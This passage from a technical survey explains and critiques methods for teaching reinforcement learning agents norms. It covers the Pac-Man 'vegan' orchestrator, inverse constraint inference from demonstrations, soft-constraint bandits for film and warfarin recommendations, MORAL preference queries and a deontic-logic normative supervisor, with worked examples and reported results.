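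$$B_k \leftarrow B_k + c\,c^\top,\qquad f_k \leftarrow f_k + c\,r,\qquad \hat\mu_k = B_k^{-1}f_k$$

The matrix B_k records how much experience the orchestrator has with the arm and in which contexts. The vector f_k adds up the rewards, and μ̂_k is the current estimate of the arm's two numbers. The next draw comes from a normal distribution centred on μ̂_k with covariance v²B_k⁻¹, where v sets how widely the draws vary. B_k starts as the identity matrix and f_k starts at zero.

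Suppose the context is just the constant 1. Then B_k is one more than the number of times the orchestrator has used the policy. If it has used π_R 9 times with an average reward of 20, the estimate for π_R is 180/10 = 18. If it has used π_C 3 times with an average reward of 16, the estimate for π_C is 48/4 = 12. With v = 10, the standard deviations are about 3.2 for π_R and 5 for π_C, so π_C still gets the higher draw about 16% of the time. As the orchestrator gains experience with both policies, the draws vary less and it settles on the better one.

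The reward r is where the norm comes in. After each move, the orchestrator calculates:

$$r_k(t) = \lambda\big(r^C(t) + \gamma V^C(s_{t+1})\big) + (1-\lambda)\big(r^R(t) + \gamma V^R(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Here r^C is the inferred reward for the move and r^R is the points it earned in the game. V^C is the constrained policy's estimate of the total inferred reward from the new state onwards, and V^R is the reward-seeking policy's estimate of the total points from that state onwards. The user chooses λ, a scalarization weight between 0 and 1 (not the Lagrange multiplier, which has the same symbol). With λ = 0 only the game's points count, and with λ = 1 only the inferred reward does.

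An ordinary bandit doesn't need V^C and V^R, because its choices don't affect later contexts. In Pac-Man, a move that earns nothing now may put the agent next to a ghost. But each value is computed as if one policy will play the rest of the game, while the orchestrator may switch policies on the next move. For example, just after Pac-Man eats a capsule, V^R can include points for ghosts that the reward-seeking policy would catch, even if the constrained policy is about to take over.

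### The learned weights

The inferred weights were 0.00284 for dots, 0.05507 for winning, −0.97059 for eating ghosts and −0.23434 for losing. Noothigattu and colleagues take the large negative weight for eating ghosts as evidence that the method learned the norm. To check that inverse reinforcement learning would recover the game's real rewards, they also ran it on 100 recordings of the reward-seeking policy. The resulting weights were 0.00244 for dots, 0.1388 for winning, 0.28249 for eating ghosts and −0.94917 for losing.

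Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so demonstrations can't determine its scale. Noothigattu and colleagues scaled the constraint weights until their absolute values had a sum similar to that of the game's rewards, which is 1,210. If the sums are made equal for both sets of weights, they compare as follows:

| Event | Reward in the game | Inferred from reward-seeking play | Inferred from ghost-avoiding play |
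|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2 | +3 |
| Winning | +500 | +122 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +249 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −837 | −225 |

Noothigattu and colleagues call the rewards inferred from reward-seeking play almost equivalent to the real ones, meaning that the same policies are best under both. But the individual values differ considerably. A ghost is worth 20 dots in the game and 116 in the inferred reward. The park example had the same limitation, since the walkers' behaviour revealed only a minimum penalty for trampling flowers. The difference doesn't matter when an agent learns from the inferred reward alone. But the orchestrator adds the inferred reward to the game's points, so the sizes of the values affect its choice.

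Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, misreport the weight for winning as 0.5507, which is ten times too large. The original preprint and conference version both give 0.05507. With the wrong figure, the scaled penalty for eating a ghost would be about −668 instead of −930.

### The jump at λ = 0.22

Noothigattu and colleagues trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each of several values of λ and tested it on another 100. The agent ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22.

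The scaled weights allow a rough prediction of this jump. Eating a ghost earns 200 points in the game and −930 in the inferred reward. If nothing else mattered, the orchestrator would be indifferent when the two cancel out:

$$930\,\lambda = 200\,(1-\lambda)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{200}{1130}\approx 0.18$$

This is lower than the observed value because it ignores V^C and V^R. At λ = 0.215, the ghost itself contributes 0.785 × 200 − 0.215 × 930, or about −43, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would already leave it alone. Since the real agent was still eating ghosts, something else in the formula must have been worth at least 43 to it. The orchestrator also chooses between whole policies, and the reward-seeking one may have been better at collecting dots on the way to the ghosts. The preprint doesn't break the reward down, so this explanation is a guess. (With the misprinted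 weight, the same calculation gives 0.23, which is closer to the observed jump, but only by accident.)

The jump is abrupt because, in any given situation, the advantage of one policy over the other changes linearly with λ and can cross zero only once, so a small increase in λ either leaves the orchestrator's preference unchanged or reverses it. Rossi and Mattei say that the setting in the film system lets a designer "smoothly transition" between following only the ratings and following only the examples. In Pac-Man, λ works more like a switch, and a designer who would accept one eaten ghost per game but not three may find no value of λ that produces this.

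The value 0.22 also has no meaning outside this experiment. If Noothigattu and colleagues had doubled the scale of the inferred weights, the one-step estimate would have been 200/2060, or about 0.1, with the same demonstrations and the same norm. A user therefore can't take λ = 0.3 to mean that the norm has 30% of the influence.

### When the orchestrator switches

For moderate values of λ above the jump, the orchestrator learned to use the reward-seeking policy until Pac-Man eats a capsule, switch to the constrained policy while any ghost is scared, and then switch back. Noothigattu and colleagues recorded an agent with λ = 0.4 playing this way. The rule makes sense because Pac-Man can break the norm only while a ghost is edible, so it can safely play for points the rest of the time.

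An earlier system by Laroche and Féraud (2017) also chose between trained policies, but it picked one for each whole episode, regardless of the state. It could not have learned this rule, because the ghosts are edible for only part of a game.

The designers made the rule easy to find. The orchestrator's only input from the game is the distance to the nearest scared ghost, which is almost exactly what the norm depends on. Its estimates for the two policies are linear in that distance, and two different lines cross at most once, so it can learn only a distance at which to switch. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the input this small to demonstrate the switching. With twenty features, most of them irrelevant to ghosts, the orchestrator would have had to learn which one mattered.

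In Pac-Man, the agent also gets plenty of warning before a violation. A violation becomes possible only when Pac-Man eats a capsule, and the scared ghosts then move at half speed, so the constrained policy usually has time to steer away. In the park example, switching policies halfway across the flower bed was too late. Many norms have no warning signal like the capsule. A delivery robot that has promised to arrive by noon may have made the promise impossible to keep by 11:00, while its reward-seeking policy was in control and no violation seemed close.

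Noothigattu and colleagues present interpretability as the main advantage of their design. An observer can see which policy is acting and trace that choice to the distance and the four numbers the orchestrator has learned, which is more than Wu and Lin's agent offers. But this explains only the choice of policy, and Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the policies themselves may not be directly interpretable. If Pac-Man turns left under the constrained policy, he may be avoiding a ghost, heading for a dot or escaping from a ghost that has recovered. The inferred reward includes values for all of these events, a blend of game points and moral penalties that Knoks and Slavkovik object to. The norm also doesn't appear in a log of the active policy, so someone who didn't already know that eating ghosts was forbidden would have to work it out from Pac-Man's behaviour.

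### Combining the objectives earlier

Noothigattu and colleagues describe two alternatives that combine the task and the norm before training the final policy. Both could use a weight like λ.

The designer can combine the two objectives at the reward stage by inferring the constraint reward from the demonstrations as before, adding it to the game's points and training a single policy on the sum. At λ = 0.3, with the scaled weights from the table, a dot would be worth about 8, winning 366, a ghost −139 and losing −417. An agent trained on these rewards would have a good incentive to play the normal game and leave the ghosts alone. It could also plan the whole game around the norm, for example by skipping a detour to a capsule it has no use for. The reward-seeking policy can't do this because it learned in a game where nothing would interrupt it.

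At the data stage, the designer records many games played by the reward-seeking policy, mixes them with the demonstrations and infers one reward function from the whole collection. But the two kinds of recording conflict over whether to eat ghosts. Suppose Pac-Man eats four ghosts in half of the games and none in the other half. The average is two per game, but an agent that values eating ghosts will chase them all, and one that dislikes it will avoid them all. No clear preference either way reproduces the average, so the inferred weight on eating ghosts could depend heavily on the proportions of the mixture.

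Noothigattu and colleagues report no results for either alternative, so the experiment can't show whether the transparency of switching between finished policies lowers the score or prevents violations.

### Where the demonstrations came from

Noothigattu and colleagues generated the demonstrations with another reinforcement learning agent, though they say they would have preferred human players. They trained this agent on the game's usual points plus a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, and replaced its chosen move with a random one 3% of the time to imitate human error. Some press coverage wrongly attributed the demonstrations to people. Dice's *How Pac-Man Might Make Artificial Intelligence Even Smarter* reported that IBM used "human-controlled gaming sessions", and Slashdot's *IBM Researchers Teach Pac-Man To Do No Harm* (2018) carried a journalist's summary that mentioned "human-influenced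 ghost avoidance".

The norm therefore started as a number that the researchers wrote into a reward function. The demonstrator learned to obey it, and inverse reinforcement learning recovered it from the demonstrator's behaviour. This is a reasonable test of the inference because the researchers can check the result against the known answer. Despite the random moves, the method identified eating ghosts as bad, and the policy trained on its reward hardly ever ate one. In a footnote, Noothigattu and colleagues note that nobody would have the exact constraint in real applications, so human demonstrations would be essential.

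The researchers also chose the method's four features in advance, including the number of ghosts eaten, so it only had to find a weight for each. Suppose the norm allowed Pac-Man to eat at most one ghost per game. A weighted count of ghosts can't express this, because every ghost adds the same amount to the reward. The learner would have to treat all ghosts as good or all as bad, however many demonstrations it was given. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest deep inverse reinforcement learning, which needs no hand-made features, as a next step.

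The designer may also have to choose a set of weights. Noothigattu and colleagues build on an algorithm by Abbeel and Ng (2004) that produces several candidate sets, and the designer picks one by inspecting the behaviour that each leads to. Noothigattu and colleagues don't explain how they chose, but a designer who has to pick the best-behaved policy needs to know beforehand what good behaviour is.

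Random moves are also an easy kind of error to handle because they follow no pattern and largely cancel out over 100 demonstrations. Human mistakes, however, tend to follow patterns. A player who tries to eat a scared ghost whenever one is within two cells would keep breaking the norm in the same situation, and the learner could mistake this for part of the norm. Players may also disagree about what the norm is. Noothigattu and colleagues expect this in real applications and suggest using information about who gave each demonstration.

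The synthetic demonstrator also makes it hard to judge the argument for having two policies. Noothigattu and colleagues expected human players to score poorly, so that adding a reward-seeking policy would help. But their demonstrator had trained on the game's full points and, by their account, played well. It was in effect a reward-seeking agent with a hand-written penalty. They don't report its score, so readers can't tell whether the orchestrated agent did better than the agent it learned from.

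Even with human demonstrations, someone would still have to set λ. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether the agent could learn λ from demonstrations too. In the experiment, they located the jump by counting the ghosts eaten at each value of λ, which requires already knowing that eating ghosts is the violation.

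## Inferring hard and soft constraints from demonstrations

In Pac-Man, Noothigattu and colleagues inferred a reward that mixed the norm with values for dots, wins and losses, although they already knew what those were worth in the game. When the task reward is known, the learner only has to infer the prohibitions it leaves out. The learner compares the demonstrations with what someone pursuing the task reward alone would do, and looks for prohibitions that explain the difference. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a practical reason for learning prohibitions separately. An agent that copies experts needs new demonstrations to learn a new task, whereas a safety rule may apply to many tasks.

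*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates constraint inference with the example of a lion on a bridge. The task reward favours the shorter route, which crosses the bridge, so an agent that knows only the reward gets eaten. If the agent has also watched experts take a longer route, it can infer that it should avoid the bridge, even if it never learns why.

### Explaining a detour

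Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They start with a "nominal" model, which contains the task reward but none of the unknown constraints. They assume that demonstrators usually choose good routes but sometimes choose worse ones, so that the probability of a route ξ grows exponentially with its reward:

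$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\text{allowed }\xi'} e^{R(\xi')}$$

Forbidding a cell removes every route through it from the sum Z, which makes the remaining routes more probable. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that removes the most probability from the nominal model without removing any demonstrated route.

Suppose people walk across a 3-by-3 grid from the middle of the left column to the middle of the right column, and each step costs 1. Counting only routes of up to four steps that never enter a cell twice, there are seven:

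| Route | Steps | Probability with nothing forbidden | Probability with the centre forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the centre | 2 | 55% | 0 |
| Four longer routes through the centre | 4 | 7.5% each | 0 |
| Along the top row | 4 | 7.5% | 50% |
| Along the bottom row | 4 | 7.5% | 50% |

The nominal model predicts that 85% of people will pass through the centre. If five people take the top row and five take the bottom row, forbidding the centre makes these ten walks together about 180 million times as probable. Each of the other cells lies on a route somebody took, so the centre is the only cell the method can forbid.

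With fewer demonstrations there would be many candidates, and forbidding everything that nobody did would always give the demonstrations the highest likelihood. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, choosing whichever removes the most remaining probability. They stop when another constraint would reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrations and the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold. This greedy search can miss the best combination, but they prove that it removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

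The test used a 9-by-9 grid and 100 simulated demonstrations. The constraints could apply to cells, moves or coloured areas. The method correctly identified constraints of all three kinds but missed others. For example, it didn't discover that moving diagonally up and to the left was forbidden, because a path to the bottom-right corner would rarely include that move even if it were allowed. Lowering the threshold produced more false constraints, while adding demonstrations reduced their number.

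Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, which makes theirs one of the few experiments here with real human behaviour. They divided the floor into one-foot cells and inferred the task reward from walks without the obstacle. The method found the obstacle, though not all of its cells, and added three constraints where there was nothing to avoid. A lower threshold might have found the missing cells, but it could also have added more false constraints.

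### Penalties for rules that people sometimes break

If an eleventh person walks through the centre of the small grid, the method can no longer forbid the centre, because that would make this person's walk impossible. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. But people sometimes have good reasons to break a rule, as when they speed in an emergency.

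Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, replaced the prohibitions with penalties, or "soft constraints". They tested the learning method further in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022). The method subtracts an unknown penalty from the known task reward, and the penalty is a weighted sum of features such as the cell, the move and the colour. It adjusts each weight in the direction of:

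$$\text{feature count expected by the model} - \text{average feature count in the demonstrations}$$

If the model expects people to enter blue cells more often than they do, the penalty for blue rises until the two counts agree.

In the 3-by-3 grid, the best-fitting penalty depends on how many people cross the centre. It is about 1.7 if half of them do, which is less than the reward lost by taking two steps, and about 3.9 if one in ten does. If nobody does, a larger penalty always fits slightly better, so the data give no upper limit. Occasional violations therefore show how much a rule matters to people, which the perfectly obedient walkers in the park could not. These estimates depend on the assumption about how randomly people choose, since a careless walker and one who cares little about the rule can behave alike.

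The penalties are in the same units as the task reward, so they avoid the scale problem that made λ = 0.22 in Pac-Man hard to interpret. Glazier and colleagues add that Noothigattu's design doesn't produce constraints that a designer could reuse in another environment. They also expect Wu and Lin's counting method to find many false constraints, because it doesn't favour a small set.

Their experiments used 9-by-9 grids with penalties of 4 for a straight move, about 5.7 for a diagonal move and 50 for each violation, and a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten failed and sent the agent in a random direction. On random grids with 100 demonstrations, the method almost never added a false constraint if small overestimates weren't counted as errors. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, with hard constraints and no failed moves, it did better than their method with few demonstrations and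 about as well with more.

The learned penalties also transferred to a new grid. Glazier and colleagues learned penalties from 50 demonstrations, then moved the start, goal, colours and forbidden cells and supplied 50 new demonstrations. Over 50 repetitions, an agent that started with the old penalties learned faster, earned more reward and behaved more like the demonstrators than one that started from scratch.

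These constraints were called soft but worked almost like hard ones. With a penalty of 50, an optimal demonstrator would take up to 12 extra straight moves to avoid a single violation, which is a long way on a 9-by-9 grid. Many of the violations in the demonstrations were probably accidents caused by failed moves rather than deliberate choices to break the rule. Smaller penalties would have better tested the method on the emergencies that motivated it.

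### Combining the task and constrained policies

After learning the penalties, Glazier and colleagues computed one policy for the task reward alone and another for the task reward minus the penalties. The second policy already balances the reward against the penalties, but they wanted an agent whose trade-offs could be adjusted and would resemble people's. They compared three ways of combining the policies.

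The greedy rule takes the action with the highest Q-value under either policy. Penalties can only lower Q-values, so if the rule compares the raw values, as its definition implies, it will always follow the task policy. The weighted-average rule converts each policy's Q-values into probabilities, combines them using weights chosen by the user, and samples an action from the result.

The last rule comes from multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model of how people choose. The agent deliberates in small steps. At each step it considers either the task or the constraints, with probabilities set by the weights, and increases its preference for actions that look better than the others on that criterion. Preferences for similar actions also weaken each other.

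MDFT can reproduce the compromise effect, people's tendency to pick a middle option. Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, while the constrained policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. MDFT can choose the middle action most often, but a weighted average of the two policies cannot, because it leaves the middle action at 1/3 and at least one of the others at 1/3 or higher.

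Glazier and colleagues tested the rules in 100 random grids with 200 demonstrations each, changing the weights in steps of 0.1. MDFT reached the goal in fewer steps than the weighted average at every setting, with fewer violations and lower penalties. Its routes were also closer to the demonstrators', especially when the constraints had a large weight.

Part of this advantage may come from acting less randomly. When all the weight is on the constraints, MDFT always takes the constrained policy's best action, while the weighted average samples from that policy's action probabilities and sometimes takes a poor one. A fairer comparison would have used a weighted average that picked the most probable action.

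The results also don't show that MDFT behaves like a person, because the demonstrations came from an optimal policy computed for the true penalties. A follow-up paper, *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), used routes that MDFT generated as its standard of human-like behaviour. Psychological research on choices supports MDFT, but neither paper compared MDFT's routes through these grids with routes chosen by people.

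### Forbidden, dangerous or merely unvisited

Demonstrators can avoid the same behavior for different reasons, so demonstrations often can't identify the constraint behind it. Scobee and Sastry describe a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². Recordings of one car might never exceed 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. Their method would infer both limits in the same way. A car with a stronger engine should still obey the speed limit but can ignore the acceleration limit, and the inferred constraints don't include this difference.

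*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) interprets detours in the opposite way. In its setting, competent people steer a robot inefficiently because the controls limit them, and the robot learns to find shorter routes than theirs. This is sensible when the controls caused the detour, but the same reasoning would lead an agent to cross the lion's bridge.

People may also avoid a cell by chance or habit. Suppose all ten people in the 3-by-3 grid take the top row. Once the method has forbidden the centre, it predicts that half of them will take the bottom row. Forbidding a cell in the bottom row reduces the divergence from 0.69 to 0. This reduction exceeds the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, so the method adds a constraint that may not exist. A single walk along the top row would have the same effect, because the divergence depends only on the proportion of walks that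 take each route.

More demonstrations help if people chose a side at random, since ten people would all pick the same side only once in 512 times, but not if everyone keeps left out of habit. More walks between the same two cells also provide no evidence about places that no sensible route passes. Glazier and colleagues reported in 2021 that missed constraints became rarer with more demonstrations, but in 2022 they stopped reporting this measure, calling it misleading because the data contain no evidence of a blocked corner that nobody approaches. Leaving out missed constraints is a reasonable way to judge the inference, but an agent later sent to that corner would still break the rule.

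Varied tasks can fill some of these gaps. Someone walking from the top of the small grid to the bottom would also save steps by crossing the centre, so a second detour would be further evidence that the centre is prohibited. A goal in the bottom row would show whether people are willing to go there. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a method that infers one constraint to explain demonstrations of several tasks. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that chooses new start and goal positions for the demonstrator, so that each demonstration reduces the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. The paper claims this is the first such method for continuous spaces, where a state can be any position, not just a cell.

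Varied demonstrators can also help to identify constraints. Earlier methods typically assumed that all experts had the same objective, so one expert's preferences could distort the inferred constraints. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) separate the constraints that all experts share from each expert's own preferences. Like Wu and Lin's method, theirs can still wrongly infer a rule from a bad habit that all the experts share.

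Other recent work deals with the data the learner needs. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, handle several types of constraint at once and allow for experts who perform the same task in different ways. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) presents a method that learned a collision-avoidance constraint for a quadcopter and a swimmer without examples of unsafe behaviour, which would be costly to collect on real machines.

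Even with ideal data of this kind, an agent can't tell a forbidden bridge from one that is dangerous because of a lion, since people avoid both on every task. The agent can treat them alike until the lion leaves. After that, only the forbidden bridge still has to be avoided, and the agent would have to ask someone which bridge that is.

### Learning from a teacher's answers

Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, let the agent ask before it starts work. This is the research behind the film recommender that Rossi and Mattei described. During a teaching phase, the agent tries actions and a teacher tells it whether each was allowed. Afterwards it gets feedback only on the reward, and it chooses the action with the highest weighted sum:

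$$\sigma\times\text{estimated reward}+(1-\sigma)\times\text{estimated acceptability}$$

It follows only the teacher's examples when σ = 0 and only the reward when σ = 1. Both estimates come from contextual bandits, the method the Pac-Man orchestrator used to choose between policies.

The film test used 1,000 films and 100 users from the MovieLens ratings database. In each round, the agent saw a film's genres and chose a user to recommend it to. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave the users random ages based on census data and wrote rules about which genres were unsuitable for which age groups. They measured regret, the average difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earned. The table shows the results for 50,000 recommendations after 100,000 teaching examples with randomly chosen actions:

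| Agent | Average regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rules and never breaks them | 0.229 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| σ = 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 |

Lowering σ from 1 to 0.75 eliminated more than 90% of the violations with almost no loss of reward. The change was more gradual than the jump in Pac-Man, probably because each combination of film and user has its own tipping point.

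The agent learned the rules better from random actions than from Thompson sampling. At σ = 0 and with the same number of examples, it committed 489 violations after learning from Thompson sampling and none after learning from random actions. This surprised the researchers, but Thompson sampling increasingly repeats actions that it expects the teacher to approve, so it may learn little about other actions.

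Following the rule reduced the agent's reward more in a second test, in which it chose doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. The agent received 39 facts about each patient and earned reward for choosing the correct dose. The added rule was to give no warfarin to patients with two invented characteristics, so following it always lost reward. With σ = 0.25 and 50,000 teaching examples, the agent had about the same regret as one given the rule, but it broke the rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 decisions (7.5%), a rate that might be tolerable for film recommendations but not for prescriptions.

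### Asking which behaviour people prefer

The user of this recommender still has to choose σ, just as the user of the Pac-Man agent had to choose λ. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) instead infers the weights from people's answers to simple comparisons, and allows for experts who disagree.

First, the method learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations, using a form of inverse reinforcement learning based on neural networks. One network learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, while the agent learns to make them harder to tell apart. The method then trains a new agent on a weighted sum of these rewards and, if there is one, the task reward. From time to time, it shows a person two examples of the agent's behaviour, τ₁ and τ₂, and asks which is better. It assumes that the person's answer follows:

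$$P(\tau_1\text{ preferred}\mid w)=\frac{e^{w\cdot r(\tau_1)}}{e^{w\cdot r(\tau_1)}+e^{w\cdot r(\tau_2)}}$$

Here r lists the total reward of each kind, and w lists the weights. If the weighted total of τ₁ is higher by 1, the person prefers it with 73% probability. Each answer makes some weights more plausible and others less so, and the method updates the agent's reward to match. It selects pairs for which either answer would rule out many possible weights.

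In the Emergency test, an agent on a 6-by-6 grid could rescue six people or earn task reward by using a fire extinguisher. It learned the value of rescuing people from 50 demonstrations, and the simulated answers to its questions put rescues first and the fire second. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. An agent trained on 1,000 comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps there. The second agent had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward, so the experiment is stronger evidence that this extra information helps than that the algorithm is better.

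The Delivery test used a 16-by-16 grid with parcels to deliver, people to help, tiles to clean and vases to avoid. One simulated expert helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues varied the desired ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, and 25 questions were usually enough for the agent to come close to it. But when 10% of the answers were random, the agent's behaviour was much further from the desired ratio.

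Peschl and colleagues also simulated a malicious person who always preferred the behaviour that broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both experts' rewards favoured avoiding vases, and so did any positive weighting of the two. But this test left out the task reward for deliveries, which did not depend on vases. In the main experiment, agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases, so a malicious person could have done damage by always preferring more deliveries.

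## Filtering Pac-Man's moves with a logic of obligations

Most of the methods above store the norm as numbers, such as a shaping reward, an inferred penalty or a weight between two policies. To change the norm, designers usually have to retrain or retune part of the agent. Designers who can state the norm in words could instead write it as a rule and check every move against it. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built such a checker for Pac-Man in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), using the same maze and vegan norm as Noothigattu and colleagues. They added more norms and longer tests in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022).

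Their agent first learns the game by Q-learning on the ordinary points, without any norms. After training, the researchers add a normative supervisor to its control loop to filter out forbidden moves, as in the park example.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3 of the maze, and a scared ghost is two cells north of him, in column 2, row 5. He can go north, east or west, or stop. The Q-values are 310 for north, 295 for east, 280 for west and 270 for stopping. Without a supervisor, the agent would go north to eat the ghost for 200 points.

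The supervisor first translates the state into facts about where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and whether each ghost is scared. It leaves out the dots because no norm mentions them.

The norm forbids eating ghosts, but the agent has no action called "eat". It can only move in four directions or stop. Constitutive rules, which define what counts as what, bridge this gap. One of them puts a ghost "in north range" if it is at most one cell from the cell to Pac-Man's north. Going north would take Pac-Man to row 4, one cell from the ghost in row 5, so this ghost is in north range. Two more rules complete the argument:

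$$\Rightarrow_O \neg\,\text{eat}$$

$$\text{scared},\ \text{inNorthRange},\ O(\neg\,\text{eat})\ \Rightarrow_O\ \neg\,\text{North}$$

The symbol ¬ means "not", O means "it is obligatory that", and the arrow with an O shows that what follows is an obligation. The upper rule makes it always obligatory not to eat ghosts. The lower rule makes it obligatory not to go north if a scared ghost is within range to the north and eating ghosts is forbidden.

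The theorem prover SPINdle derives the conclusions that follow from the facts and rules. Here it derives that going north is forbidden and finds no prohibition on the other three moves. East has the highest Q-value of those three, so the agent goes east.

The ghosts move at random, so this one might have moved away, letting Pac-Man go north without eating it. Neufeld and colleagues deliberately made the rules cautious, so any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost counts as eating one.

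The prover's log records which rules led to each conclusion, so an observer can see that the supervisor ruled out moving north because of the vegan norm. A log of the orchestrator's choices shows only which policy was acting. The norm is also easy to change, since deleting one rule allows Pac-Man to eat orange ghosts. But somebody has to write the constitutive rules by hand, which requires knowing exactly how a ghost gets eaten in this game. A supermarket robot would need similar rules for what counts as hurting a child.

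### Exceptions and duties that follow a violation

A few lines of ordinary code could enforce a plain ban on eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues used defeasible deontic logic because they wanted to handle more complicated norms as well. Deontic logic is the logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions. "Defeasible" means that further information can overturn a conclusion. Three rules for the park with the flower bed illustrate the main features:

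| Kind of norm | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | park ⇒ₒ ¬trample | In the park, trampling the flowers is forbidden |
| Exception | emergency ⇝ₒ trample | In an emergency, this prohibition lapses |
| Duty after a violation | trample ⇒ₒ replant | Anyone who tramples the flowers must replant them |

To prove an obligation, the prover needs a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It then checks that every rule for the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. On an ordinary day in the park, no opposing rule applies, so the prover can derive that trampling is forbidden. In an emergency it can't, because the exception applies.

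The wavy arrow marks a defeater, a rule that can block a conclusion but can't establish one. The emergency therefore permits people to cross the flowers but doesn't oblige them to. If paramedics had a duty to take the shortest route, the designer would write an ordinary rule for them and rank it above the prohibition. Without a ranking, the two rules would block each other and the prover would derive neither obligation.

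The duty to replant is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when somebody has broken another obligation and is easy to confuse with an exception. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a standard example in which a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. This is an exception, so a fence there breaks no norm. A white fence inland is still a violation, though a lesser one than a brown fence.

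Standard Deontic Logic, the oldest formal system of this kind, can't represent the example. A white fence is a fence, so in that system a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the original prohibition on having one.

### When every move is forbidden

If a scared ghost is close on either side of Pac-Man in a corridor, both directions could lead to eating one. So could stopping, because a ghost may move into his cell. The supervisor then looks for the "lesser evil". It takes each move in turn, assumes that this move is obligatory, and runs the prover again. The move's score is:

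$$\text{score} = \text{rules applied} - \text{rules defeated}$$

The supervisor scores each move by assuming that Pac-Man must make it. Assuming that he must go north, for example, defeats every rule that forbids going north, so a move that breaks more norms gets a lower score. The supervisor keeps the moves with the highest score and uses the Q-values to break ties. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who held that one should prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

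They tested the scoring with a contrary-to-duty rule that requires Pac-Man to be standing still if he eats a ghost. In a position from an earlier game, one scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and another was around a corner to the northwest. With the new rule, the supervisor recommended only stopping, since that would break one norm, while going east or west would break two.

Counting broken rules ignores how serious each violation is. If each flower bed had its own rule, a robot that had to choose between breaking one promise and stepping on two flower beds would break the promise. The count also depends on how the designer writes the rules, because splitting one prohibition into two equivalent rules can double its influence.

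### Vegan and vegetarian games

The 2022 tests used two trained policies. The "hungry" policy had learned to chase scared ghosts for points. The "safe" policy was trained without a distinction between scared and dangerous ghosts, so it had learned to avoid both. Each policy trained on 250 games and then played 1,000 test games under each norm. The "vegetarian" norm protects only the blue ghost.

| Policy | Norm | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per 1,000 games | Orange ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
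|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None | 90.5% | 1,208 | 7 | 60 |
| Safe | Vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | 5 | 15 |
| Hungry | None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 870 | 870 |
| Hungry | Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 | 20 |
| Hungry | Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 790 |

With the vegan norm, the hungry policy ate 43 ghosts instead of about 1,740 and won just as often. Its average score fell by 398 points. The uneaten ghosts, at 200 points each, account for about 340 of those points, and the rest probably comes from longer games, since the agent loses a point at every step.

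The safe policy with no norm scored almost as much as the hungry policy under the vegan norm. A designer who wanted only a vegan Pac-Man could therefore have come close to that result by never training the agent to hunt ghosts. The supervisor's advantage is flexibility. Without further training, the same hungry policy also followed the vegetarian norm, sparing every blue ghost while earning points for eating orange ones.

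The supervised agent broke the vegan norm about as often as Noothigattu's constrained policy, which ate three ghosts in 100 games. But that policy learned from 100 demonstrations, while the supervisor needed only a few rules.

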